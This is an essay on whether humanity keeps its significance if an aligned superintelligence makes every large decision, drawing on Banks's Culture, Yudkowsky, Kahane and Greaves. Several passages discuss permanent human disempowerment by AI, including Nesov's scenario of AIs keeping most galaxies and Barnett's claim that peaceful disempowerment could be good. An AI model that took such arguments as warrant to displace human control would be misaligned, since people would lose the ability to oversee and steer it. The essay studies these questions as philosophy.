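# Human significance under aligned superintelligence: whether humanity can still matter in a good future it does not steer

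## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Moral philosophers who study human significance under aligned superintelligence ask whether people would lose something important if artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than they are took good care of them and made every decision that shapes the world's future. A well-known fictional example of such a future is the Culture, a civilisation that the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks invented for a series of ten books. In *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis on the series, Norman dates it from *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 to *The Hydrogen Sonata* in 2012 and describes the Culture as Banks's "personal utopia".

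The Culture, a fictional society created by Iain M. Banks, has some thirty trillion people, who live for around four hundred years each, in good health and without money. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its large ships and population centres. Banks adds in *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay first published online in 1994, that nobody there exploits anybody else and that human labour has become hard to tell apart from a hobby.

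In *Amputation of Destiny*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises Banks's society for making the Minds its main characters. He quotes a passage from *Consider Phlebas* in which the Culture can meet every desire of its citizens from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless". Its remedy is Contact, an organisation that studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in their history for their own good. Most citizens don't take part themselves, but Contact's good works let them feel "vicariously useful". Banks also has the Culture match the amount of supervision in its factories to the number of people who would like to supervise something, so some jobs exist because people want to have them. Both remedies address whether citizens feel useful, which is a separate question from whether they are useful when machines could do the same work better.

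### The scenario

An aligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than people at nearly everything and reliably acts for their good or on their considered wishes. In the philosophical case, without the plots and rival empires, somebody builds one. People then live long, free and happy lives, while the AI makes every decision that shapes the wider future.

The scenario leaves out most of the usual reasons to fear advanced AI. Humanity survives, and nobody is poor or lives under a tyrant. The AI is not misaligned, meaning that it has no aims that conflict with people's good. People still choose whom to marry, what to study and where to live, and these choices change their own lives and their neighbours'. But their choices do not determine which stars are colonised, what new kinds of mind come into existence, or how the next million years go. At that scale humanity has lost its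 causal influence, the power to change how later events go. The question is what, if anything, could still be wrong with this future.

Some people will say that a species that cannot decide its own future is not free, whatever liberties its members have, and they may be right. The scenario grants only personal freedom, so as to leave open whether humanity can be free without collective self-rule.

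The scenario is meant to hold everything else fixed while one thing changes, not to forecast the future. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) starts from a similar supposition, that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. In a passage quoted in Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom likens the exercise to a "philosophical particle accelerator", because extreme conditions let us see what our values consist of. However, intuitions about extreme cases may be poor evidence. People who imagine the scenario can easily bring back something it excludes without noticing, such as a suspicion that the machines have hidden aims.

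### Importance, meaning, welfare and agency

Anyone who calls human life in the scenario "pointless" could have at least four different complaints in mind.

One is about importance, or significance, which is how much something matters within a given domain compared with the other things in it. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane, who has done the most detailed work on the idea, points out in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that importance depends heavily on this comparison. Ben Jonson would have been a far more important writer if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had stayed the same. The choice of domain matters as well. Kahane gives the example of a slip of the tongue that offends a client and perhaps derails a career. The slip is less bad in itself than a headache, but it is very important within that career and unimportant in the history of the country.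 The example also shows that an act can be important without having anything else a person might want from it, since the speaker did not intend the slip, is worse off for it, and finds no meaning in it.

Meaning in life is what makes a life worth caring about beyond how pleasant it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), most analytic philosophers agree that meaning is good for its own sake, that it comes in degrees, and that it differs from both happiness and moral rightness. Standard examples are love, discovery and art. A woman might nurse her father through years of dementia because nobody else will. She loses sleep, savings and friends, so her own life goes worse for her. She had little choice, and hardly anyone outside the family knows or would have reason to care. Most people would still find those years meaningful.

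Philosophers disagree about how far meaning depends on importance. Glasgow (2022), in *The Ordinary Meaningful Life*, argues that a life gains no meaning from being important. Someone may find fulfilment in crocheting a sweater, and a Nobel prize would not add meaning merely by being rarer and grander. He acknowledges that most philosophers who have written on the subject disagree, holding that, other things equal, a more important undertaking makes for a more meaningful life. A loss of importance could bring a loss of meaning if they are right, but not if Glasgow is.

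Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Something can be good without being good for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. A two-week seaside holiday planned entirely by a friend can raise a person's welfare even though it changes nothing in the wider world, adds little meaning to their life, and requires no decisions from them.

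Agency, finally, is a person's capacity to set her own aims and act on them. Unlike causal influence, it doesn't depend on how far the effects of her actions reach. A prisoner who decides what to think about has agency but almost no influence. Glasgow mentions somebody in a midlife crisis who wants to spend all his time and money on a motorcycle. If he buys it against everyone's advice and soon tires of it, the choice was entirely his own, but it did nothing for his welfare or the meaning of his life, and it made little difference to anyone else.

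These notions are distinct but related. Wolf (2010) argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that meaning itself involves some agency, because it arises when a person loves something that deserves it and is able to do something about it. Kahane similarly argues in *Importance, Fame, And Death* that being important can be good for a person, but only if the importance comes from a positive impact and reflects that person's agency. For example, people who long to matter would take no comfort in a slip of the tongue that had momentous consequences.

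The scenario specifies less about these four than it first seems to. People are happy and keep agency within their own lives, but humanity loses its influence over the wider future. This leaves open whether humanity also loses its importance, and how much meaning remains in people's lives. It also leaves open whether their welfare is high, because happiness and welfare may not be the same thing.

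### Humanity's significance and an individual's

"We would no longer matter" can be about each of us individually or about humanity as a whole. Philosophers of meaning make the same distinction between the meaning *in* a person's life and the meaning *of* life, which, if it belongs to anything, belongs to the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them now write about the individual.

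In this scenario, the collective reading is more troubling than the individual one because few individuals have much importance to lose. Kahane observes that, among billions of other people, nearly all of us are unimportant even on the scale of a nation. Mandela and Elizabeth I were exceptions. If an AI makes the large decisions, nobody can become important in the way Mandela was, but almost nobody would have done so anyway.

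Humanity as a whole is different, because what people do together has decided a great deal, at least on Earth, and might one day decide what happens well beyond it. Philosophers call importance "cosmic significance" when they judge it against the whole universe across all time. Many of them have dismissed the notion as confused, but Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that they are mistaken. Someone who accepts the notion can care about humanity's cosmic significance without overestimating her own. She may see her work as a small contribution to a very large joint effort, like a scholar who knows he is writing what Kahane calls a "footnote to a footnote to Plato". If that effort no longer affects anything, the character of her contribution changes too, even if her daily work stays the same. A collective loss can therefore also be a loss for individuals who saw themselves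 as part of the effort.

### What is good for a person, and what makes a future good

Whether such a loss makes anyone worse off depends on what welfare consists in. Philosophers usually sort the answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham valued pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined an "experience machine" that gives its user any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel, without her ever learning that they aren't real. Many people say they would not plug in, and infer that something besides experience must be good for them. Hedonists reply that these intuitions may be untrustworthy, and that people who try to write real novels and make real friends probably get more pleasure than people who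 aim at pleasure itself.

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This explains what is wrong with the machine, since its user wanted to write a novel and has not written one. People can want foolish things out of ignorance, so many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. This restriction does not exclude the desire in a case John Rawls made famous, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all the relevant facts and still wants above all to count blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. Others conclude that getting what we want makes our lives go well only if it is worth wanting.

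Those others tend towards objective list theories, which hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge, friendship and autonomy, are good for people in a way that neither pleasure nor desire explains. Critics find this elitist, because it implies that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Perfectionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as one of these theories, explains what belongs on the list by holding that a good life consists in developing and exercising human capacities to a high degree.

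The most important division for this scenario is between subjective and objective theories of well-being. On a subjective theory, as PhilPapers' *Well-Being* defines it, something is good or bad for you only if you have a certain attitude towards it, or would have that attitude under ideal conditions. The end of humanity's influence would then harm only people who mind it or would mind it on reflection. An objective theorist can say that it also harms people who don't mind it and never would.

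Pluralists think that several distinct things are good in themselves, but they can think this about either of two subjects, which are easily confused. Pluralism about welfare is the claim that several things are good for a person, as on an objective list. Pluralism about whole futures is the claim that welfare is not the only thing that makes one future better than another. Justice, beauty, or the fact that a civilisation made its own history might also count. Welfarists reject this second claim because they think that well-being is ultimately the only value. Neither pluralism implies the other. A hedonist about welfare can still believe that a future with great art is better than an equally pleasant one without it, and a welfarist can think that many things are good for people while holding that only welfare makes a future better.

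Given this distinction, one could hold both that the scenario is worse than a future that humanity steers and that no person in it is worse off. Welfarists will find this puzzling, since they think a loss has to fall on someone. But many people already accept a similar view, for example when they think a wrongdoer should get the punishment he deserves even if it benefits no one.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

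The scenario is about who decides the wider future, but discussions of life after AI more often begin with work. Bostrom supplies the standard terms for those discussions, distinguishing two ways in which human effort might stop being necessary.

Shallow redundancy is the end of jobs, when machines do practically everything that people used to do for pay. Hammerton reports that Bostrom regards the resulting loss of purpose as relatively superficial, because a society could build a culture of leisure around art, sport, nature, games and conversation. The Culture's citizens live roughly like this. Banks told the magazine Strange Horizons that they make art, but only as amateurs, because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling.

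Deep redundancy goes further, because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, including self-improvement. Hammerton relays two of Bostrom's examples. A person without a job might still run to stay fit or study to learn a language. In a deeply redundant world, tiny robots can condition her body while she sleeps, and an AI can edit her brain so that she knows the language. She no longer needs to run or study to get these results, so if she still does either, it has to be for its own sake. Bostrom is on the whole optimistic about such lives, partly because he thinks other goods could make up for whatever meaning they lack.

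Redundancy means that nothing depends on human effort, whereas the scenario stipulates that humans in fact have no influence on the largest scale. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. An AI could decide the fate of the galaxy while people still had to exercise to stay fit. And people whose effort nobody needs could, in principle, still make the final decisions about where their civilisation goes, much as an owner can run a firm that would do better without him.

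Nearly everything philosophers have said about human significance concerns two disagreements. The first is whether significance requires causal influence. If it does, humanity becomes insignificant on the large scale once it no longer affects what happens at that scale. The philosopher David Benatar ties importance to causal impact, while Kahane denies the link and holds that only the difference something makes to value counts. The second disagreement is whether losing significance is bad for anyone. A person could agree with Benatar about what significance requires and still think that losing it is not bad, because people who live long, free and happy lives don't need it.

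## The view that humanity matters only while it shapes the future

On the strictest view of human significance, humanity matters only while it helps decide what happens next. An aligned superintelligence that took over the major decisions would then end our significance, however well it treated us. The best-known criticism of such a future is Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny*, part of Fun Theory, a series of posts about what would make a very long and comfortable future worth living in. Yudkowsky never states the strict view outright, and parts of his argument count against it, but few people have expressed the feeling behind it so clearly.

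### The lion in Narnia

Yudkowsky illustrates his main complaint with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children arrive in Narnia and help Aslan, a talking lion, defeat the White Witch, who has imposed an endless winter. Yudkowsky points out that Aslan doesn't need them, because he was already leading the armies before they arrived and he defeats the Witch himself. The children are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky thinks the plot would have made more sense if Lewis had left Aslan out and let the children lead the armies. He has the same complaint about Christianity, on which Lewis modelled the story, and about the Culture, where the Minds do what Aslan does.

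The comparison is useful because nothing bad happens to the children. Aslan is kind and on their side, and they end the book as kings and queens. Their only loss, if it is one, is that the victory would have come without them, which is roughly humanity's position in the scenario. One reader of the essay objected that Aslan created the lesser minds of his world, whereas in the Culture the lesser minds created the greater ones. Having created the Minds might give people some claim to what the Minds do, but people are still as unnecessary as the children.

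A better reason for caution is that something can make a story worse without making a life worse. Readers want the children in a story to be in real danger, but they wouldn't want that for actual children.

### The same life without the Minds

Yudkowsky moves from stories to lives by asking readers to hold the quality of life fixed. Would they prefer to have the Culture's technology, health, wealth, freedom and opportunity without any Minds, or the same life with the Minds in charge? Readers who dislike the Culture's fixed intelligence and four-hundred-year lifespan may assume that those problems have been solved too. Neither world has poverty or ill health, so if the two differ only in the presence of the Minds, people who prefer the world without them must see something bad in that presence itself.

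An imagined critic in the essay answers that the question is silly, since nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth they produce. Yudkowsky replies that the critic has admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil. That doesn't follow, because someone can say that a comparison is impossible without saying which option would be better. But he is right that we can need something and still wish we didn't, as patients who need chemotherapy do.

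The test doesn't measure how large the loss is. A person might prefer the world without Minds and still choose the Culture over the present world without hesitation, for four centuries of good health.

Removing the Minds also changes two things at once, because people then make the large decisions and have nobody above them. A third world, equally pleasant, could separate these changes. It has no Minds, but natural forces determine everything on the large scale and people can do nothing about it. Someone who wants humanity to have influence should dislike this world about as much as the Culture, while someone who only dislikes having superiors should find it acceptable. Yudkowsky's phrase "main characters" covers both wishes, so a preference for his world without Minds could come from either.

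### The need to be needed

Yudkowsky's main complaint about the Culture is that the Minds don't need the humans, and yet "the humans need to be needed". He also has several lesser complaints. The Culture's games are very complicated but have no lasting consequences. When people want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out for themselves. They have little reason to become stronger, and after four hundred years they are no cleverer than before.

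From there, the argument is roughly that people need to make a contribution others depend on, and others depend on it only if things would go worse without it. Things would not go worse without a person's work if a Mind could do it better and in an instant. So people in the Culture can't meet this need, and inventing jobs for them doesn't help, because the Minds could do those jobs too. Yudkowsky dismisses such jobs as "cute little roles".

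Yudkowsky applies this to Contact's good works, which Banks calls the Culture's only justification for its easy life. The Minds could do that work better and faster by themselves, and rescue work ends once everyone is safe. Yudkowsky concludes that life in the Culture must either be good enough to justify itself, as "an end rather than a means", or change.

The most doubtful step is the claim that a better substitute makes a person unnecessary. A four-year-old who wants her father to read to her needs him in particular and won't accept a Mind with a finer voice. If being needed in this way is enough, people in the scenario can have it at home without shaping the future. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that people also want to be useful in the work that decides how things turn out. He says they need "a destiny to make for themselves". His remedy is to keep superintelligences off the humans'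 "playing field", or to give human-level minds a different emotional makeup from ours.

### What Yudkowsky is not against

Yudkowsky does not oppose minds greater than ours. He thinks it obvious that the Culture's citizens should grow into Minds themselves, at what he calls a "eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", a pace that suits a flourishing life. Once people had grown up this way, they could decide what sort of galaxy to make and who should live in it. They might then create new people as Minds from the start, or create people who don't feel overshadowed by anyone.

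He also objects only to new superior beings in our vicinity, and doesn't claim that the mere existence of such beings makes human life pointless. He believes reality is so large that it already contains vast numbers of minds far greater than his own, and this doesn't trouble him. If greater minds already exist elsewhere, humanity was never the main character of the whole universe, and he is defending its place only in the part it can affect.

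Yudkowsky also proposes that the first superintelligence should not be sentient, meaning that it should have no subjective experience. One reason is that nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of sentient mind. He also worries that an AI that modelled people in enough detail might create real people inside its own calculations. To prevent this, its designers would need a "nonperson predicate", a test that picks out computations that are definitely not people. Yudkowsky admits to some confusion on the subject, but he thinks an AI without experiences is probably easier to build than that test. Finally, creating a sentient superintelligence might settle that humanity has handed its role to a successor, and he thinks that is too much for one person to decide for six billion others.

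A machine without experiences may not be a character, and so may not take anyone's place in the story, but it could still make every decision. Replacing Aslan with a clockwork lion that beat the White Witch would not have made the children any more useful. Yudkowsky recognizes this, since he asks separately whether a nonsentient superintelligence should choose the galaxy's future for us or leave the choice to people who have had time to grow. In the scenario, the AI does choose, so people have the same influence whether or not it has experiences.

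### Objections from readers

Some readers who commented on *Amputation of Destiny* doubted the plan for growth. One, Zubon, pointed out that among six billion people somebody's ideal pace will be "really really fast". That person would become a Mind long before anyone else, and may then make everyone else's efforts as unnecessary as the machine would have. Yet it seems unfair to limit one person's intelligence because other people aren't ready for it.

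Yudkowsky answered that time need not run at the same speed for everyone. A society could slow down the people who grow quickly, so that they gain no more ability per calendar year than their neighbours, or it could separate them from everyone else. He thinks such limits solve a problem of competition, because if others are allowed to grow as fast as they like, you may have to grow faster than you would prefer to keep up. This didn't satisfy later commenters. One expected people to care a great deal about their own speed and to resent whoever stayed ahead.

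A more basic difficulty is that Yudkowsky relies on a "singleton", a single agency with power over everybody, to impose these measures. The measures are meant to prevent one human from overshadowing the rest, but the singleton would already overshadow everyone. The best reply is probably that enforcing a rule is different from ruling. Drivers who have agreed on a speed limit don't feel overshadowed by the speed camera. A machine that only enforced an agreed limit on growth would leave all other decisions to people.

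Another reader objected that Banks's humans do need the Minds, because without them someone greedy for military glory would eventually wreck the civilisation. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint that the Minds don't need people. A patient who depends on a surgeon isn't thereby useful to the surgeon. The same reader recalled that a few humans in the novels can make the right decision every time, and that the Culture greatly respects them. This answers the complaint for those few, but does little to answer it for the rest of the Culture's thirty trillion citizens.

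This reader also had an economic argument. Even a country that is worse at making everything can gain from trade by specialising in what it is least bad at, so Minds should still gain from having people make something. Somebody replied that if a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either, together they can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the matter that makes up the human could make a second Mind, the two Minds could produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Trade therefore gives Minds no reason to keep people when the two compete for resources. An aligned superintelligence would keep people anyway, for their own sake, and could then gain from trading with them, but the gain in this example is only one widget in 501, which is unlikely to satisfy anyone's wish to be needed.

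The bluntest objection came from a reader who wrote, "I do not care, as long as story continues." This reader had never expected to be the main character and saw no reason to mind who was. One answer is that Yudkowsky is talking about humanity as a whole, and people can care about the standing of a group in which they are nobody special, as football supporters do. But if someone doesn't care about that either, Yudkowsky can't point to a mistake they have made.

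Another commenter suggested that people who need to be needed should live where they are needed and let everyone else join the Culture. That won't work if the disagreement is about who runs the whole world, because a superintelligence in charge of everything would also govern the people who dislike it, and a ban on Minds would also apply to people who would enjoy their company. Yudkowsky's best argument here is that people who wait can still create Minds later, whereas people who have created them may never regain the power to decide. That favours waiting as long as it does little harm, and his question assumes that nobody has to make a heroic sacrifice.

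### Permanent disempowerment

Some people go further than Yudkowsky and say that even a fully aligned superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe, though one of the better kinds, because it would make humans obsolete. Invention and scientific discovery would be permanently out of people's reach, and a machine's discoveries would not console those who wanted to make them themselves. Someone who holds this view might still want very capable AI systems that have no aims of their own, strengthen human thinking, and leave the choice of goals to us.

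Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, calls a related outcome permanent disempowerment. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that it is likely if AI development continues on its present course and soon produces systems that can advance technology without human help. The AIs he describes would care about people only slightly, about as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if sparing it were safe and took almost no resources. He thinks this is enough for people to live very well. Farm animals suffer because farmers get something out of them, but a superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to make their lives worse. However, humanity would get only a tiny fraction of the roughly four billion galaxies that Nesov estimates are within reach of colonisation, and the superintelligence would keep the rest.

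He mostly means that people would lose the chance to grow. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people confined to a sliver could never become the equals of the AIs in charge. *Levels of Doom*, which uses the same terms, distinguishes disempowerment from extinction and from "eutopia", a future that is good for humanity. In a eutopia, people who want to can become more than human, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run", even if that is as difficult as world-class success is today. A future in which AIs only let some people grow into "purely ornamental roles" does not qualify. *Levels of Doom* concedes that not everyone will find disempowerment undesirable, since many people already feel both disempowered and content.

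The AI in the scenario is fully aligned and wouldn't keep the galaxies for itself. It might let people grow until they could take the decisions back, so their loss of influence would be temporary. If it never let them do so, their position would be much like the one Nesov describes, except that the AI would be kinder.

The existence of a superintelligence also doesn't by itself take people's decisions away. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics, which carry out everything people do without making their choices any less their own. An AI meant to follow people's decisions would still have to work out what they would decide, and it couldn't decide much for them without replacing their choices with its own. A superintelligence could therefore in principle leave people with influence, although it isn't obvious that being consulted in this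 way amounts to steering the future.

### Is a loss of influence a catastrophe by definition?

Writers on AI risk often list disempowerment next to extinction, but this doesn't prove that disempowerment is terrible, because they don't all mean the same thing by it. In a discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung explained that he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction, neither of which occurs in the scenario. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term for a permanent loss of humanity's meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, with no realistic way to get it back, perhaps while people stay numerous and prosperous, which does fit the scenario. The paper treats this loss as an existential endpoint, but adds that doing so involves a moral judgement about which forms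 of influence matter.

Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (*The precipice*, 2020). If "potential" means what humanity can bring about by its own actions, the scenario is a catastrophe by definition, because people can no longer bring about anything on a large scale. If it means how good humanity's future can still be, the scenario is a catastrophe only if it is much worse than the futures it rules out.

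Ord's words support both readings. He describes our potential as whatever people could bring about "through the combined actions of each and every human". But he also writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". His example of such a loss with civilisation still intact is a world "with little or no value", which does not describe a future of long, free and happy lives.

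Ord also counts any new moral agents we give rise to as part of "humanity". If the superintelligence is a moral agent, then humanity in his sense still runs the universe and has kept its potential on either reading. This fits oddly with Yudkowsky's complaint, because an AI that is more like a person displaces people more as main characters, yet also makes it easier to say that nothing has gone wrong by Ord's definition.

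Convergence Analysis suggests defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of the potential of humanity or its descendants "to cause morally valuable outcomes". It accepts that such a catastrophe might not be bad at all, since somebody else might cause those outcomes instead. A good future steered by an aligned superintelligence could be a harmless catastrophe of this kind if the AI doesn't count as our descendant.

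Other definitions count an event as an existential catastrophe only if it is bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining one as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She also considers definitions in terms of lost expected value and lost potential, and suggests, without claiming a watertight argument, that they are equivalent on the best understanding of potential. On her account, even replacing *Homo sapiens* with AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the AI is intelligent and sentient.

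Some invented numbers show how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100. Humanity would achieve 40 on average if it ran its own affairs, allowing for wars and blunders, and an aligned superintelligence would achieve 95, leaving aside any value in people making the decisions themselves. If potential is the power to bring things about, handing control to the AI destroys humanity's potential. If a catastrophe is a loss of expected value, the handover is a gain of 55. It is a loss on balance only if making the decisions is worth more than 55 in itself, which is more than everything else humanity would have achieved. Greaves allows in principle that a sufficiently large loss of something other than welfare could count as a catastrophe. But somebody would have to argue that this loss is that large, because it doesn't follow from a definition.

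Bostrom's early paper *Existential risks* contains another possible standard. He calls a risk "terminal" if it would either annihilate its targets or permanently cripple them so badly that they have far less chance of living "the sort of life they aspire to". A lifetime prison sentence is one of his examples. By this standard, losing influence might be terminal for people who aspire to decide what becomes of the galaxy but matter little to people who aspire to raise children and garden.

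### Does wanting it make it good?

Yudkowsky openly relies on what people want. He says we have only our own preferences to construct the future from, so a preference for staying the main characters is "highly informative", though not conclusive. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's intuitions about good futures differ greatly from other people's. He asked the point of "just hearing his wish lists" and wanted arguments that engage with moral philosophy. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't see what further argument there could be. He thinks people who disagree about what is worth having for its own sake can only share the mental images that bring out their preferences.

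Philosophers often argue this way too, as Nozick does with his experience machine. But they also ask what explains a preference, because some explanations give us reason to discount it. A boy's wish to be his mother's favourite doesn't make it good that she has one. The wish to be the main character could likewise be a wish for status. Not everyone can satisfy that wish, though one later commenter on the essay thinks almost everyone has it. Another commenter suggested that a childhood of science fiction and Modern Orthodox Judaism had given Yudkowsky unusual values. People may also want to be the main character because they feel unsafe depending on someone else.

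The fact that the wish to steer the future has causes doesn't prove it mistaken. The wish to know whether one's spouse is faithful has causes too, and most people would keep it after learning what they are. We could test the wish to steer the future in a similar way by supposing that the Minds work in secret and are never discovered, so that no one loses status or worries about them. A person who still objects wants real influence. Her objection is better evidence than Yudkowsky's own test provides, but it is evidence only about what she wants.

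In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) post *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett argues that peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He compares it to the aristocracy's loss of influence after the Industrial Revolution, which people don't generally regard as bad. Aristocrats no doubt wanted to keep their leading position, but that did not make the old order better. The comparison is imperfect because aristocrats lost their power to other people, whereas in this scenario no human gains what humanity loses. Still, it is a good reason not to conclude that the world is worse just because a group minds losing its leading position.

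The inference works best on a desire theory of welfare, but then the loss harms only people who want humanity to steer its own future, and later generations without that desire would lose nothing. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he treats designing new people who aren't bothered by the Minds as a solution. If steering the future were valuable whatever anyone wanted, those people would still be missing something, and their design would only hide the loss.

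Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that many people now alive may want a say in what becomes of the universe, and that nobody should unilaterally take that from them. This claim could be true whether or not influence is what makes humanity matter. Yudkowsky would have trouble holding the strict view that humanity matters only while it shapes the future, because he criticises the Culture for justifying its existence entirely by its good works. He says that if it isn't valuable enough without them, it might as well not exist. The strict view needs the separate premise that importance requires causal influence, which Kahane denies.

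## The view that importance depends on value rather than causal reach

If Kahane is right that importance doesn't require causal influence, humanity could hand every large decision to a superintelligence and still be the most important thing in the universe. That would depend on who else exists, and especially on whether the machines have lives that can go well or badly.

### Making a difference to value

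Kahane sketched the idea in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* and developed it in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, published in the Journal of Moral Philosophy in 2021. His Value Impact view holds that how important something is within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value there, compared with the other things in the domain. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself rather than as a means to something else, and the total is the balance of good and bad. Most important things are important because of their effects. The death of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, for example, was bad in itself, but it matters to historians because of the war that followed.

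On Kahane's account, important things also deserve attention and concern in proportion to their importance. We call a cogwheel important for the working of a clock, but this gives people a reason to think about the cogwheel only if they already care about the clock. He thinks that people who worry that humanity is unimportant mean the kind of importance that deserves attention whatever one's goals are.

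A thing can become less important without becoming less valuable. Kahane quotes a letter Walt Whitman wrote to his mother after a week among wounded soldiers, which said that "nothing we call trouble seems worth talking about". Whitman's ordinary troubles were presumably as bad as they had been a week earlier, but they no longer deserved much attention beside the soldiers' injuries.

Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, defines a thing's significance as its value divided by the value of everything in the universe. He imagines a universe where the only thing of moral concern is the torture of one child. The significance of her torture is 1, the maximum. If ten thousand children suffer the same torture, the significance of hers falls to 1 in 10,000, though it is no less terrible for her. Dividing by the size of the universe instead would be absurd, because her torture would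 then become more significant if the universe shrank from the size of a football field to the size of a bedroom.

The fraction gives an implausible result when goods and harms cancel out. Kahane raises the case of Napoleon, who was obviously important but may have done about as much good as harm. If the two were exactly equal, he made no difference to the total and would count as unimportant. Kahane suggests looking at how much Napoleon changed which things had value, but he isn't sure that this solves the problem. Adding the sizes of the goods and harms, instead of subtracting one from the other, would make Napoleon important again, but it would depart from the original definition because it wouldn't measure a difference to the overall balance.

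### If we are alone

Many people feel that humanity can't matter much in a universe this large. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this worry was confused, because cosmic significance would require objective value, meaning value that doesn't depend on anyone's concerns, and he thought no such value exists. Kahane replies that the size of the universe has no bearing on whether objective value exists. If science rules it out, it would rule it out even in a tiny universe. And people who think all value comes from human attitudes can still compare the value of things on a cosmic scale, just as people who think mathematics is a human creation can still calculate the age of the universe.

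Kahane then argues that our cosmic significance depends on whether we are alone in the universe. He calls this the Solitary Significance argument.

1. The Value Impact view is correct.
2. It follows that a thing's importance on the cosmic scale depends on how much difference it makes to the intrinsic value of the whole universe, compared with other things.
3. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, the value of the universe just is the value of that thing, which therefore makes the greatest possible difference to it.
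4. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
5. So if nothing beyond the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is important on the cosmic scale.

It would be as important as anything can be. This conclusion depends on there being no life elsewhere, which nobody knows, and it applies to all life on Earth. To extend it to humanity in particular, Kahane adds the common assumption that people, and the things people can do, have far more value than other animals. Benatar objects that the argument would give toads an impressive cosmic significance too. Kahane accepts this and doesn't find it odd, because a toad would be astonishing if there were no life anywhere else.

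Almost everybody accepts that life on Earth has intrinsic value, including pessimists, who think that value is negative. The claim that nothing else has intrinsic value is easier to doubt. If the Grand Canyon is valuable in itself, then presumably so are the canyons on Mars and countless other planets, and their combined value might outweigh ours. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because there are so many canyons out there. He suggests that canyons have value only when somebody contemplates them, or else that no amount of their value could compete with the value of beings who think and feel. By the same reasoning, people would be no less important if a superintelligence filled the galaxy with splendid structures that nobody ever visited.

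### Whether people crave causal power

Hughes (2017) argues in *Do we matter in the cosmos?* that Kahane has misunderstood what troubles people. Writers who lament our insignificance, such as Pascal and John Updike, describe how small we are and how briefly we last. None of the passages Hughes quotes mentions other civilisations, which is strange if other civilisations are the real threat to our significance. Hughes adds that his own feeling of unimportance doesn't go away, and if anything gets worse, when he imagines that the universe is otherwise empty.

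Hughes's explanation is that our smallness makes us notice how little power we have. Something can be significant as a cause even if no value is at stake. Meteorologists might call a body of warm air significant because it turned a storm into a hurricane, even if the hurricane reached only uninhabited land. Humanity has hardly any causal significance in the universe, whether or not it has neighbours. Hughes suspects we would feel "rather pleased with ourselves" if we could steer distant stars and bend the universe to our purposes.

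Kahane calls this the Causal Impact view, on which cosmic significance is just causal influence on the cosmic scale. He points out that the star-steering example doesn't test it fairly, because people with that much power would use it for something worthwhile, such as settling other planets. So he imagines a device that changes the orbits of lifeless planets in faraway galaxies. These planets could never have life, so moving them makes nothing better or worse. People with this device would have immense causal reach. They might enjoy it at first, but they would soon notice that they had no reason to move a planet one way rather than another. Kahane says that if it's pointless for Sisyphus to roll one rock up a hill, it is just as pointless to roll billions of them across the universe.

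The device shows that causal power alone isn't a kind of importance worth having, and Hughes largely agrees. He says that power is valuable only as a means, and that despair over our lack of it in a mostly irrelevant universe is a form of narcissism. But his main claim was about where the feeling comes from, and an imaginary device can't settle that psychological question. Kahane does have an explanation for the silence of Pascal and Updike. Things usually become less important as we consider them on a larger scale, so people assume the same happens to humanity on the largest one. So they may be worried about importance in Kahane's sense but wrong about what it depends on.

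A superintelligence could easily give people the orbit device. It could let them vote every year on how to arrange the dead planets of a distant galaxy, and carry out the result. Humanity would then have enormous causal influence, but hardly anyone who regretted the loss of human influence would think this had restored it.

### Effects that make a difference to value

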